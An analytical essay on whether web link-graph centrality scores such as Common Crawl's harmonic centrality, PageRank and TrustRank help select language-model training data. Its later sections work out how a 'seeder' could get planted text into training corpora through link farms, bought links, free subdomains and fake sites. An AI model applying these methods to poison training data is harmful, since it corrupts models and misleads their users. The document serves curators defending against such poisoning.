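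Common Crawl's reason for ranking hosts suggests that its centrality scores are based on incoming paths. It built its first graph in 2017 partly to get a ranked list of hosts for expanding its crawl. It knew roughly 320 million of the 385 million hosts in that graph only from links on other sites. It hadn't fetched any of their pages in the crawls it was using, so the graph contained no links out of them. A score based on outgoing paths would have been zero for all of these hosts and couldn't have helped Common Crawl choose which ones to visit.

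The top sites Burns lists, which are Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia, also fit a score based on incoming links. Facebook keeps most of its pages behind a login, so a crawler finds few links leading out of it, but a huge number of sites link to it. Burns also tells site owners that one link from a well-connected site could raise their score more than dozens from isolated ones, which makes sense only if incoming links count.

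Common Crawl's scores are therefore almost certainly based on incoming links, despite the printed formula. A curator can check this in the published files by looking up hosts with no outgoing links. If any has a harmonic centrality above zero, the score can't be based on outgoing paths.

It is less clear whether links marked "nofollow" count. Website owners use this mark to tell search engines that they don't vouch for a link, and many forums and blogs add it automatically to links that visitors post. Common Crawl states that its graphs include all types of links, which suggests that nofollow links count, but its examples are images, scripts and fonts, and it doesn't mention nofollow. If they do count, a link in a reader's comment under a newspaper article brings a site just as close to the centre of the graph as a link chosen by the editors. For a curator who uses these ranks to judge reputation,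 it is safer to assume that nofollow links count until someone has tested it.

### How the ranks guide the crawl

Common Crawl knows of far more hosts than it can visit in a month. Its February 2026 crawl collected 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, an average of 46 pages each. The graph it built from this crawl and the two before it contained 288.6 million hosts.

Common Crawl initially used the ranks mainly to find new pages. Blog posts from 2017 to 2019 describe side crawls that started from the home pages of the highest-ranked sites, usually 25 to 80 million, and followed links for a limited number of steps. In October 2018, the crawler started from 40 million domains and went up to ten steps. Common Crawl also drew random samples from all the links it had found, which gave low-ranked sites another chance of being crawled. In July 2019, the random sample supplied 2.0 billion addresses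 and the side crawl 1.8 billion.

A site owner can also list pages for crawlers in a file called a sitemap. However, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* explained that Nagel had the crawler fetch a share of the pages in sitemaps only for "important" domains. A sitemap therefore may not get Anna's tide articles fetched if no other sites link to them.

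According to Burns, Common Crawl now visits sites with higher harmonic centrality more often. But a high rank doesn't guarantee that the crawler will fetch most of a site, because it obeys robots.txt and limits its requests to avoid overloading servers. As a result, Common Crawl warns, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented among the pages it captures. According to Common Crawl (2026), the crawler also returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so a page missing from this month's crawl may be in an earlier one.

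### What the crawler leaves unfetched

Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, tested whether the crawler covers hosts with high-quality pages most thoroughly. For each of 5,654,186 hosts in a crawl from February and March 2024, he compared coverage, the share of the host's known addresses that the crawler had fetched, with the share of those fetched pages that passed GneissWeb, a quality filter made by IBM. "High-quality" here means that the filter keeps the page, not necessarily that a reader would think it good.

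The rank correlation between the two figures was −0.08, where 1 means they always rise together and 0 means no consistent tendency. Most hosts were almost fully crawled, which helps explain why the correlation is so close to zero. On the least-crawled hosts, however, the median share of high-quality pages was 20%, compared with 4% on the nearly complete ones. The result held across six crawls from 2021 to 2024, with correlations ranging from −0.057 to −0.151.

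This is weak evidence about harmonic centrality, because coverage depends on a site's size as well as its rank. The crawler can fetch every page of a dozen-page personal site whatever its rank, but it can't do the same for a newspaper archive with a million pages. The missing pages fit this explanation. Hosts under .uk made up 6.1% of the total and held 23% of the estimated missing pages. Ostendorff couldn't classify about 80% of the hosts, but news publishers and scholarly sites dominated the rest. Many other sites link to large publishers, so limits on fetching may explain these gaps better than low ranks do.

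Ostendorff estimates that this one crawl left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched at addresses that Common Crawl already knew. The method assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as likely to pass the filter as its fetched ones. For example, if a host has 10,000 known addresses and 200 of the 1,000 fetched pages passed the filter, the method applies that 20% rate to the other 9,000 and counts 1,800 missing pages.

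The assumption could be wrong in either direction. The estimate would be too low if the crawler reached home pages and category lists first and left the articles behind. It would be too high if the crawler reached the articles first and left calendars, search results and printable copies. Ostendorff also doesn't allow for overlap between crawls, so a curator who combines many of them may already have some of the 58 million.

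According to the same estimate, 62% of the missing pages are on 369,534 hosts, or 6.5% of those Ostendorff studied. He selected these hosts because they had below-median coverage and were in the top tenth for their share of high-quality pages. Some probably qualified only because the few pages the crawler fetched happened to be good, so the true concentration may be lower. Ostendorff doesn't regard the mismatch as a defect, because Common Crawl set out to sample the web for many purposes, not only to train language models.

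Most of these hosts were almost fully crawled, so a small site created to spread planted text might not need a high rank to have most of its pages collected, as long as the crawler visits it at all. But the 5.65 million hosts are a small fraction of those that Common Crawl visits in a month, and the crawler may have covered the others less thoroughly.

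## Whether link-graph signals select better training data than content filters

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested whether links can identify useful training text. Three of them trained language models on the selected pages, and in all three a quality classifier beat every selection made from links alone. One study got its best score by combining the two, but the gain over the classifier was small and may be due to chance. None of the four measured whether links help keep out false or planted text, which is another reason a curator might use them.

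### Sorting a finished corpus by PageRank

Li and colleagues ran the simplest test in 2024, while building DCLM. They took web text that had already passed rule-based filters, looked up the PageRank of each page's host in Common Crawl's link graph, and dropped pages whose hosts weren't in the graph. They split the remaining pages into fifths by PageRank and trained a model of about a billion parameters on each fifth, plus one on pages from all five. They scored the models on DCLM's core tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

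| Pages used for training | Core score |
|---|---|
| All five fifths | 27.8 |
| Highest PageRank | 26.1 |
| Second fifth | 27.3 |
| Third fifth | 26.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 26.3 |
| Lowest PageRank | 27.1 |

The fifth with the highest PageRank scored lowest. If PageRank identified better text, scores would fall from the highest-ranked fifth to the lowest. Every fifth also scored below the mixture, perhaps because each contains a narrower range of sites.

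The differences between the fifths are probably too small to interpret. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues trained on nearly the same full pool and got 27.5 instead of 27.8, and they acknowledge that they couldn't properly study how scores vary between runs. The pages selected by the quality classifier scored 30.2, which is a clearer difference.

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, got a similar result for a method they label PageRank, which scored 39.6, compared with 39.8 for random selection. (They averaged plain accuracy, so their figures aren't comparable with those above.) They actually ranked hosts by eigenvector centrality rather than PageRank. In eigenvector centrality, a site's score is proportional to the total score of the sites that link to it. Unlike PageRank, this measure counts a link from a directory of a million sites as much as a link from an equally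 central site that links to only three.

The team cites earlier work in which the two measures ranked sites similarly. Still, Common Crawl publishes PageRank for the graph they used, so they could have tested PageRank directly without computing it themselves. Their result is best treated as a test of a related measure, and it agrees with Li and colleagues' finding.

### Choosing pages during a crawl

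A crawler must choose pages before seeing them, so links might be more useful at that stage. *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated this choice on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. The crawler started from 10,000 random pages, followed links, and stopped after collecting 20 million pages, about 2% of the total.

They compared three ways of choosing which pages to crawl next. The first prioritized pages with the most incoming links (indegree), a stand-in for PageRank because the two correlate closely. The second chose at random, and the third prioritized pages that scored highest on Li and colleagues' quality classifier. They then trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection. For an upper limit, called an oracle because it uses information a real crawler wouldn't have, they trained another model on pages from the top 10% of the whole index,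 as ranked by the same classifier.

| How the crawler chose pages | Core score | Share of the oracle's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 15.6 | 69.5% |
| Randomly | 17.5 | 78.1% |
| Highest classifier score | 21.3 | 95.3% |
| Oracle | 22.4 | 100% |

Even after filtering, the link-based crawl scored lower than the random one. When both crawlers collected twice as many pages and the classifier kept the better half, the link-based crawl reached 83.3% of the oracle's score and the random crawl reached 87.7%.

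The 95.3% figure slightly overstates the third crawler's performance because the classifier that guided it also defined the oracle. A different classifier might have found an even better set of pages. The crawler had to download each page before it could score it. Yu and colleagues estimate that it needed only 21% as many pages as the link-based crawler to reach the same performance, counting only the pages it kept. The figure is 48% if all the pages it downloaded are counted.

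The experiment may also slightly understate the value of links as a measure of reputation. It counted links to individual pages, whereas reputation belongs to a site. If the count includes links within a site, the top-ranked pages will often be home, contact and login pages, because every menu links to them, and these rarely contain much text worth learning from. The search engine had presumably also kept a lot of spam out of its index, so the experiment would show little of any benefit links have in avoiding spam.

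Links did help the third crawler find good text, because pages that high-scoring pages linked to tended to score highly themselves. Knowing which pages link to a page may therefore be more informative than knowing how many do.

Ostendorff ranked whole hosts instead of pages. He took 3.0 million pages on 532,628 hosts from an early 2024 crawl, scored them with ten classifiers, and simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of them. Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them in random order, depending on the classifier. An oracle that knew the share of good pages on every host collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. (A crawler can get much closer to the oracle by sampling a few pages from each host first.)

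PageRank did about as well as harmonic centrality. Measured with Li and colleagues' classifier, ordering by PageRank collected 0.73 times as many good pages as random order. The ratio was 1.47 with a classifier for educational value and 1.56 with Nvidia's general quality classifier. Ordering by harmonic centrality also made the collection less varied, with 223 top-level domains, such as .org or .fr, compared with 422 for random order.

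Ostendorff didn't train any models, so his results depend on whether the classifiers recognise useful text. The classifiers often disagree. Across 462,494 pages, the scores from Li and colleagues' classifier had a correlation of −0.46 with those from Nvidia's. His pages also came from Common Crawl, where centrality already influences which hosts are visited. If the hosts it never visits are mostly junk, centrality is already improving the data in a way this simulation can't measure.

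### How language distorts the comparison

Language affects both a host's centrality and the quality score a classifier gives it, which makes the relationship between the two hard to measure. Suppose two English hosts have centralities of 8 and 10 and quality scores of 0.01 and 0.02, while two French hosts have centralities of 2 and 4 and quality scores of 0.28 and 0.30. Within each language, the more central host scores higher. But if a curator ranks all four together, the French hosts have the highest scores and the lowest centralities, so centrality looks like a sign of bad text.

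Li and colleagues' classifier learned from English examples and isn't suited to judging pages in other languages. Ostendorff found that it gives hosts in other languages a median score of 0.29, compared with less than 0.001 for English hosts, but this gap isn't evidence that their pages are better. The correlation between the classifier's scores and harmonic centrality was −0.083 across all hosts, but +0.064 among English hosts and +0.017 among the others.

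Pooling English and non-English hosts can also make centrality look more informative than it is within either group. Nvidia's classifier scores English hosts higher, and the correlation between its scores and centrality was +0.167 across all hosts but only +0.127 among English hosts and +0.012 among the rest.

Centrality is still not a good guide when the languages are separated. The highest correlation Ostendorff found within a language group was 0.237, between centrality and educational value on English hosts. Squaring it gives 0.056, so the centrality ranking accounts for less than 6% of the variation in the educational-value ranking. On non-English hosts, centrality had correlations of 0.14 and 0.19 with the scores from two multilingual classifiers.

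Ostendorff suggests that mixing different parts of the web may also explain why Li and colleagues found no benefit from PageRank. Differences in language, at least, are unlikely to be the reason, since selecting by links did no better than random selection in either Li and colleagues' pool, which had already been filtered for English, or Yu and colleagues' crawl, which contained only English pages. Ostendorff's other, more convincing explanation is that highly central hosts contain both good and bad pages, which a single score for the host can't separate.

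### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

The most favourable evidence for link signals comes from WebGraphMix, a method that doesn't assume central sites are better. Badoni and colleagues proposed that a model learns general patterns from well-connected hosts and specialised facts from peripheral hosts, which have few connections, so their method takes pages from both ends of the ranking. It uses two centrality measures that Common Crawl doesn't publish.

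Betweenness centrality measures how often a site lies on the shortest routes between other sites:

B(x) = Σ σ(s, t | x) / σ(s, t)

The sum covers every pair of sites s and t other than x, where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t and σ(s, t | x) is the number of those routes that pass through x. In the earlier example of five sites, the only shortest route from the forum to Anna's site passes through the newspaper and the university, so it adds 1 to each of their scores. The newspaper scores 5, the university 2, and the other three sites 0. The forum has the same harmonic centrality as the university, but its betweenness is 0 because no shortest route between two other sites passes through it.

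Katz centrality is closer to PageRank:

K(x) = τ + η × Σ K(y)

Each site x starts with the same amount, τ, and adds a fraction η of the full score of every site y that links to it. η has to be small, or scores would grow without limit as they passed around loops of links. With τ = 1 and η = 0.25, the newspaper scores 2.64, the university and the forum 1.91 each, Anna's site 1.73, and the seeder's site 1.00.

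Badoni and colleagues gave every page in a filtered and deduplicated corpus its host's score. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens and 412-million-parameter models on 8.2 billion tokens. Some models were trained only on text from the most central hosts, some only on text from the most peripheral, and others on mixtures in which central hosts supplied 25%, 50% or 75% of the text. The table gives average accuracy on 23 tasks for the selections based on betweenness and, for comparison, three other selections.

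| Selection | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.5 | 39.8 |
| Most central hosts | 31.1 | 39.4 |
| Most peripheral hosts | 31.6 | 40.0 |
| Half central, half peripheral | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| Quality classifier | 34.5 | 42.3 |
| Classifier combined with the half-and-half mixture | – | 43.8 |

These results don't support using centrality as a measure of reputation. In the larger models, choosing central hosts lowered the average and choosing peripheral hosts raised it slightly. Katz centrality gave the same pattern, with 39.2 for central hosts and 40.5 for peripheral ones. The results only partly support the hypothesis about what models learn from each kind of host. Peripheral hosts improved scores on science and factual knowledge by about a point, but they also improved symbolic reasoning almost as much as central hosts did.

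The mixture did better than either end alone but worse than the classifier, and the combination did best. It narrowly beat the best purely content-based method in the comparison, which weights pages by topic, format and quality and scored 43.4. If the gain is real, it requires little compute. The betweenness scores took less than six hours on four GPUs, whereas the content-based method required training 512 small models to choose the weights.

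#### Is the gain real?

The first reason to doubt it is that Badoni and colleagues tried ten selections based only on centrality at the larger size and reported the best one, the half-and-half mixture, as their method. The ten averaged 40.3, half a point above random selection, and three of them did worse than random. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so if all ten were equally good and differed only by luck, we would expect the best to beat their average by about 1.2 points. The mixture beat it by 1.1. There is therefore little evidence that the mixture is better than the other nine selections, and the group's advantage over random selection depends on a single training run with random selection.

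Results from the smaller models add to the doubt. The best of the ten selections at that size beat random selection by only 0.1 points, and the half-and-half mixture scored one point below random selection. The best selection at each model size ranked eighth at the other.

Badoni and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with model size because small models have less capacity to use the different kinds of information. This is possible, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. It also fits poorly with Li and colleagues' tests of many data curation methods. Their rankings from 400-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those from 7-billion-parameter models, so a method that helps usually shows some sign of it in small models.

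Three erratic tasks also account for 57% of the half-and-half mixture's total lead over random selection. The mixture led by 7.7 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, by 7.3 on completing sequences of brackets, and by 5.7 on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. Without these tasks, its average gain falls from 1.6 points to 0.8. The law school test has only 230 questions, so 5.7 points is about 13 more correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, the small model trained on random pages outscored the large one, 26.8% to 24.1%, which suggests that scores at this level are mostly noise.

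The combination with the classifier looks more reliable, but the evidence depends on a single run of the classifier alone, which did unusually badly on two tasks. All 18 versions of the combination that the team tested at the larger size beat that run, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The run scored 21.9% on CommonsenseQA and 50.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which was worse than random selection did on both. Those two tasks account for 63% of the best version's lead. On the other 21, the best version beat the classifier by an average of only 0.6 points.

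Centrality may have had little influence on these combined rankings. Before combining the scores, the method converts each one with the formula exp(*s* − max *s*). The highest betweenness in the graph is 0.198, so every host's converted score falls between 0.82 and 1. Nearly all hosts have a betweenness below 0.00001, so they would all get almost exactly 0.82. A classifier score between 0 and 1 would become a number between 0.37 and 1. If the code follows the printed formula, multiplying the two scores gives a ranking that depends almost entirely on quality, except for a few giants such as Facebook and Google. In that case, something other than centrality probably caused most of the improvement.

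The results are consistent with either a small benefit from sampling both ends of the link graph or no benefit. Repeating the random, classifier-only and combined runs several times would help show which is right. Each of the larger models takes about 90 hours on four GPUs, which many research groups could manage.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The 23 tasks test skills such as finishing sentences, answering school science questions, and finding answers in a passage. Most of the factual questions have uncontested answers. None of the tasks covers whether a recent event happened, which kettle is safest, or how an AI system should behave. A model could absorb every claim in the Pravda network's articles without scoring lower on the bracket-completion task.

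The tasks would also miss a planted trigger like the one in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so a curator who chose between two corpora by their core scores would not know that one contained the planted documents.

A quality classifier doesn't fill this gap, because it can give well-written text a high score even when the text is inaccurate. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the type of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. The filter gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, but favoured school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas. Li and colleagues' classifier learned from different examples, so it may behave differently, but nobody labelled those examples as true or false. It would probably score a seeder's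 clear but false explanation about as highly as a clear and true one.

Links contain some of the missing information. Kondrup and colleagues tested how well links predict news sites' combined expert ratings, which range from 0 to 1. One model used only links, giving each site random starting numbers and learning to combine them with its neighbours' numbers in the link graph. Another used only the text of the site's pages, and a third used both.

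| Information used | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same guess for every site) | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Links | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Text | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

Links reduced the average error by 23% and text by 29%. Using both reduced it by 34%, so links add information that the text doesn't provide. A simpler model that used basic features such as the number of links in and out had an error of 0.145, so the improvement doesn't come just from counting links. In another test, the network did better when it could use information from three links away instead of one. As in Yu and colleagues' crawl, a site's neighbours seem to be more informative than its number of links.

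This is the best evidence that links could help a curator judge truthfulness, but it falls well short of showing that they can defend against seeding. The link-only model made the largest single error, 0.763, perhaps on a site with few links. Kondrup and colleagues also removed domains with fewer than three links from the graph, and the experts had mostly rated established outlets. A site created last month to support a false story would probably have been missing from both the graph and the experts' ratings.

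They ran a second test on their larger set of reliable-or-unreliable labels, where accuracy was 68.9% with links alone and 83.6% with links and text. These figures are less relevant to planted claims because nearly all the labels came from phishing collections. When the team trained a combined model only on the misinformation labels and tested it on everything, its accuracy was 47.1%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The features that identify misinformation sites evidently don't help much in recognising phishing sites.

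The link-only model also stopped working within a month. Trained on October 2024's graph, it scored 47.5% on November's, and the model trained on November's scored 54.0% on December's. A model that also used text kept its accuracy at around 80% in the following month. The team blames the link-only model's drop on the changing web, since only about half of the links survived from one month to the next. But the random starting numbers may be part of the problem, because a model can learn to recognise particular sites by them. Centrality is much steadier. Ostendorff found that hosts' centrality ranks had a correlation of about 0.85 with their ranks 15 months earlier.

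A curator might reasonably accept slightly lower benchmark scores for a corpus that is harder to manipulate. The experiments above give a rough idea of the loss. Keeping only central hosts lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points in Badoni and colleagues' larger models, and keeping only the top fifth by PageRank lowered them by 1.7 points on Li and colleagues' scale. The gain in resistance to manipulation, if any, is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to plant documents on hosts with different centralities, select a corpus by each method, and test what the resulting models had learned.

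### Room for manufactured sites

The half-and-half mixture has the best link-only score, but a seeder would probably prefer it too. It reserves half of the corpus for hosts at the edge of the link graph, where a manufactured site, created mainly to spread or support planted text, usually begins. Selecting only central hosts would exclude such a site.

The effect could be large. Badoni and colleagues selected 28 billion tokens from a corpus of about 200 billion, so random selection would give each page a 14% chance of inclusion. If a curator instead filled half the quota from the most central hosts and half from the most peripheral, starting at each extreme, every page in the most peripheral 7% would be included. Those pages would be about seven times as likely to be included as under random selection. The middle 86%, which probably includes pages from many ordinary businesses, clubs and local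 newspapers, would be excluded.

Betweenness makes the peripheral end particularly easy to reach. A site has a betweenness of zero if it has no outgoing links or if no other site links to it. A new site therefore only has to be in the graph, get crawled, and pass the text filters to end up there. Adding the quality classifier wouldn't necessarily help, because the combined recipe selects peripheral pages with high quality scores, and a competent seeder would try to write such pages.

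Centrality does not distinguish many honest sites from manufactured ones. The ten hosts with the lowest betweenness in Badoni and colleagues' graph include a Stockholm producer of dance films, a blog of personal poetry, and a Canadian club's page of raffle rules. Their pages may well be worth training on.

High betweenness isn't an entirely reliable sign of quality either. Facebook, Google and YouTube have the highest betweenness, and English Wikipedia comes tenth. Three of the hosts above Wikipedia are little-known sites with miscellaneous articles, including an introduction to business marketing and a promotion for a shuttle service between Denver and Vail. It is unclear why they rank above Wikipedia, but it is probably not because they are more useful to readers.

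## What it costs to raise a site's centrality

Favouring central hosts keeps out manufactured sites only if their owners can't cheaply make them central. Common Crawl warns that spammers can inflate PageRank with link farms, which are groups of sites created to raise a target's score by linking to it. It considers harmonic centrality harder to game, which is true for link farms. But a single link from a well-connected site can raise harmonic centrality far more than a large farm can, and researchers have bought links for a few cents each.

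### How a link farm raises PageRank

Suppose a seeder owns a target site and *k* farm sites. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) showed that the target's PageRank is highest when every farm site links only to the target and the target links only to farm sites. They wrote about single pages, but the same algebra applies to sites.

Let P be the target's score, F the score of each farm site, n the number of sites in the graph, and a the damping factor. E is the score that reaches the target through links from sites the seeder doesn't own. Each farm site gets its share of the random jumps and an equal part of what the target passes on:

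F = (1 − a)/n + aP/k

The target gets its own share of the jumps, the outside score, and most of the score of every farm site:

P = (1 − a)/n + E + akF

Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = E + (1 − a)(ak + 1)/n + a²P. The last term is score that left the target, passed through the farm and came back. Solving for P gives

P = [E + (1 − a)(ak + 1)/n] / (1 − a²)

If the target didn't link back to the farm, its score would be only the part in square brackets. With the usual damping factor of a = 0.85, 1 − a² is 0.2775, so linking back multiplies the target's score by 3.6. The score rises because the imaginary reader who follows random links keeps moving between the target and the farm instead of leaving.

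Each farm site adds a/(1 + a) divided by n, or about 0.46/n, to the target's score. The scores of all n sites add up to 1, so the average score is 1/n, and each farm site adds about 46% of that. A farm of 10,000 sites therefore gives the target about 4,600 times the average score, even if no other site links to it.

Rearranging the links can't raise the farm's total score, which stays at the average score times the number of sites if no outside site links in. It can only move score from the farm sites to the target. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that two seeders with equally large farms can each raise their target's score by a further 85% if the targets link to each other instead of back to the farms, with the whole gain coming from the farm sites' scores.

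### One good link and harmonic centrality

A farm raises harmonic centrality much less. Each site can add at most 1 to the target's score, so 10,000 farm sites that nobody else links to can add at most 10,000, however the seeder arranges them.

That is tiny compared with the score of a well-connected site. Only hosts with outgoing links can contribute to another host's score, and Common Crawl's graphs from the summer of 2026 had roughly 60 million of them. Suppose each one can reach a newspaper in exactly three links. The newspaper's harmonic centrality is then 60 million / 3 = 20 million. If the newspaper links to the seeder's site, all 60 million hosts can reach that site in at most four links, so the site's score is at least 15 million. Without the newspaper, the seeder would need 15 million farm sites to get the same score.

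Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes harmonic centrality as a measure of how reachable a site is from all the others, which supports using incoming paths here.

The same link adds much less to a site's PageRank because the newspaper's score is divided among all the sites it links to. Suppose the newspaper has 100,000 times the average PageRank and links to 10,000 sites. Its link gives the seeder's site 0.85 × 100,000 / 10,000 = 8.5 times the average PageRank, and a farm that links back to the site raises this to about 31 times.

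| Score | Gain from 10,000 farm sites | Gain from one link from the newspaper | Farm sites needed to match that link |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank (average site = 1) | 4,600 | 31 | 67 |
| Harmonic centrality | 10,000 | 15 million | 15 million |

The figures for the newspaper are invented, but the contrast depends little on them. If the newspaper linked to only 100 sites, its link would add as much PageRank as about 6,700 farm sites, still far fewer than 15 million.

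The seeder can also pass most of the gain to other sites. If the seeder's site links to 10,000 other manufactured sites, the 60 million hosts can reach each of those in at most five links. Each one then scores at least 12 million, or 60% of the newspaper's score, without lowering the first site's score. With PageRank, all these sites would have to share the small amount that came through the newspaper's link. A seeder who wants to spread planted text over many hosts would therefore gain much more from one good link under harmonic centrality than under PageRank.

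A second link from a similar newspaper would add little, because most hosts can already reach the site in four links. To get a much higher score, the seeder would need links that shorten those paths, which only sites more central than the newspaper can provide. This makes it hard to reach the very top, even though getting close to the centre may be easy.

### From a score to a rank

A site with 75% of the newspaper's score could still rank far below it. In the earlier example of five sites, Anna's site had 71% of the newspaper's harmonic centrality and came fourth. In the larger example, every site the newspaper links to has a score of at least 15 million, and every site those sites link to has at least 12 million. Links from other newspapers raise scores in the same way, so millions of sites may have similar scores.

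A seeder or curator can find out exactly how many from Common Crawl's rank files, which list every site's score and position, though each file is several gigabytes. The lookup tool on Common Crawl's statistics site is easier to use, but it covers only domains that have been in the top 1,000, so it doesn't help with an ordinary site.

How high a seeder's site needs to rank depends on what the rank is used for. Common Crawl's side crawl of October 2018 started from 40 million domains, so even an extremely obscure site could be included, and one good link might be enough to get it in. That link might not be enough for a curator who kept only the top 1% of the 119.7 million domains in the summer 2026 graph, or about 1.2 million domains.

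### Free hostnames and uncrawled farms

The owner of example.com can create a.example.com, b.example.com and thousands of other hostnames without paying for each one. In Common Crawl's host graph, each hostname can serve as a separate site in a link farm. The domain graph merges them into one site and drops the links between them. At $10 to $15 per domain, a farm of 10,000 sites in the domain graph would cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year to register, while a farm of the same size in the host graph could use a single registration.

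The domain graph also protects against link farms made of free blogs, as long as it merges all the blogs on a platform. If a curator separated them to give each blogger their own score, someone trying to raise a site's centrality could use free blogs as a link farm again.

Even on a free hostname, a farm site's link to the target can't enter the graph until a crawler fetches the site. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that a target's links back to its farm also help get the farm crawled, since a crawler that finds the target can follow them to the other sites. They add that a spammer could put each farm page on its own domain, because search engines at the time usually crawled every domain in the registrars' databases.

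Getting Common Crawl to visit the farm is harder, because harmonic centrality guides its crawl and new farm sites start with almost none. A farm big enough to replace the newspaper's link would need 15 million visited hosts, a third of the 45.5 million that Common Crawl visited in February 2026. Even a small farm raises a site's centrality only if the crawler visits it during the three months that go into a graph. The limit on what Common Crawl fetches probably protects harmonic centrality from farms better than the price of domains does.

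Large farms are also conspicuous. In the arrangement that raises the target's PageRank most, every farm site has the same links and therefore the same score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list unnatural regularities like this among the ways to detect a farm. A seeder can hide them by varying the links, but this lowers the target's score.

### Why fake sites can fool any symmetric score

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation score can rule out Sybil attacks, which use many fake identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on which site is which. PageRank and harmonic centrality are both symmetric.

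For the proof, suppose a seeder makes a fake version of each of the five sites in the earlier example and copies all the links between them. The fake newspaper has the same position in the copy as the real one has in the original, so a symmetric score must give them equal scores. The seeder's newspaper therefore ties for first place without a link from anyone else. Both newspapers have a harmonic centrality of 4.00 and a PageRank of 0.208, half the original figure because there are now twice as many sites.

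*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton et al., 2018) treats ranking as a game between a spammer and a ranker. The spammer can create new sites for free and can take over any existing site at a cost, except for a few trusted ones. A ranking's spam resistance is the lowest ratio of the spammer's cost to the share of the total score the spammer captures. The paper shows that any ranking that doesn't use the trusted sites has a resistance of zero.

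Zero resistance means that a spammer can get some score without taking over an existing site, though not necessarily enough to matter. PageRank fails the test because every new site receives a share of the random jumps, even if that share is one part in several hundred million. To match the newspaper's 20 million in harmonic centrality, a seeder would need at least 20 million fake sites, and the crawler would have to visit them all. The theorem doesn't account for the crawler's limited number of fetches, which makes it hard to get that many fake sites counted. The theorem still rules out any formula that recognises honest sites from the pattern of links alone.

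### Spreading trust from chosen sites

The way around the theorem is to tell the formula which sites are real. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed this in 2004 with TrustRank. People choose a set of trusted sites, called seeds, and a program computes PageRank with one change, which is that the random jumps lead only to the seeds:

T(x) = (1 − a) × s(x) + a × Σ T(y)/L(y)

The sum is the same as in PageRank. With m seeds, s(x) is 1/m for each seed and 0 for every other site.

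A farm site now gets no score from random jumps, so the earlier derivation gives the target a score of E/(1 − a²), where E is the trust that arrives from outside the farm. This formula doesn't depend on the number of farm sites, so a farm of a million sites raises the target's score no more than a farm of one. If no path leads from a seed to the target, its score stays at zero.

The target still multiplies any trust it receives by 3.6. The table uses the five-site web with the newspaper as the only seed. In the last column, the newspaper has added a link to the seeder's site, which now links only to a farm that links back.

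| Site | TrustRank before the link | TrustRank after the link |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.492 | 0.280 |
| University | 0.209 | 0.079 |
| Forum | 0.209 | 0.079 |
| Anna's site | 0.089 | 0.034 |
| Seeder's site | 0.000 | 0.286 |

One link from the trusted newspaper moves the seeder's site from last place to first. The effect is this large only because the newspaper in this example links to just three sites, whereas a real one links to thousands and would pass far less trust to each. But TrustRank doesn't solve the problem, because a seeder who can't benefit from fake sites can still benefit from a link on a trusted site, or on a site that a trusted site links to.

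Farach-Colton and colleagues compare two ways of dealing with this. The first scores only the trusted sites and gives everything else zero, which amounts to an allowlist. Nobody can manipulate it, but it doesn't distinguish among the rest of the web's sites. The second, Min-PPR, computes a separate score from each of several trusted sites and keeps the lowest. A seeder with a link near only one trusted site gains little, because the scores from the others remain low.

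One paper proves that Min-PPR resists spam well without distorting the ranking much, provided that a reader following random links soon has about the same chance of being on any given page, regardless of where they started. According to the paper, Google used Min-PPR because people there believed it resisted spam, although nobody had published an analysis of it. Min-PPR wouldn't stop every bought link, such as one from a major newspaper, which is probably close to all the trusted sites.

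The model also assigns costs to whole sites rather than single links. This doesn't affect whether spammers can manipulate the rankings in the paper, but it would matter a great deal for harmonic centrality, where a seeder needs only a link from the newspaper, not the newspaper itself.

For a curator of training data, the choice of seeds would matter as much as the formula. Seeds taken from well-known English-language outlets would pass little trust to good sites in languages those outlets rarely link to. The curator could instead choose seeds using professional ratings, but a site like Anna's would then depend, as with an allowlist, on being noticed by someone close to the rated outlets.

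### What links cost

In *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) tested the market for links. They registered 12 expired domains, restored the old content, and left the sites alone for at least four months. They then bought one package of links for each site, for $427 in total, and tracked the sites for three months.

| Price of package | Packages | Where most links appeared | Links reported by the seller |
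|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 4 | User profiles on existing sites (3), private blog network (1) | 26 to 74 |
| $24 to $30 | 4 | Private blog networks | 5 each |
| $59 to $86 | 4 | Private blog networks, with some guest posts, directories and comments | 7 to 281 (one seller gave no figure) |

The price of a link ranged from about 8 cents to $8.40. A private blog network is a group of sites made to look like ordinary blogs, whose owner sells links from them.

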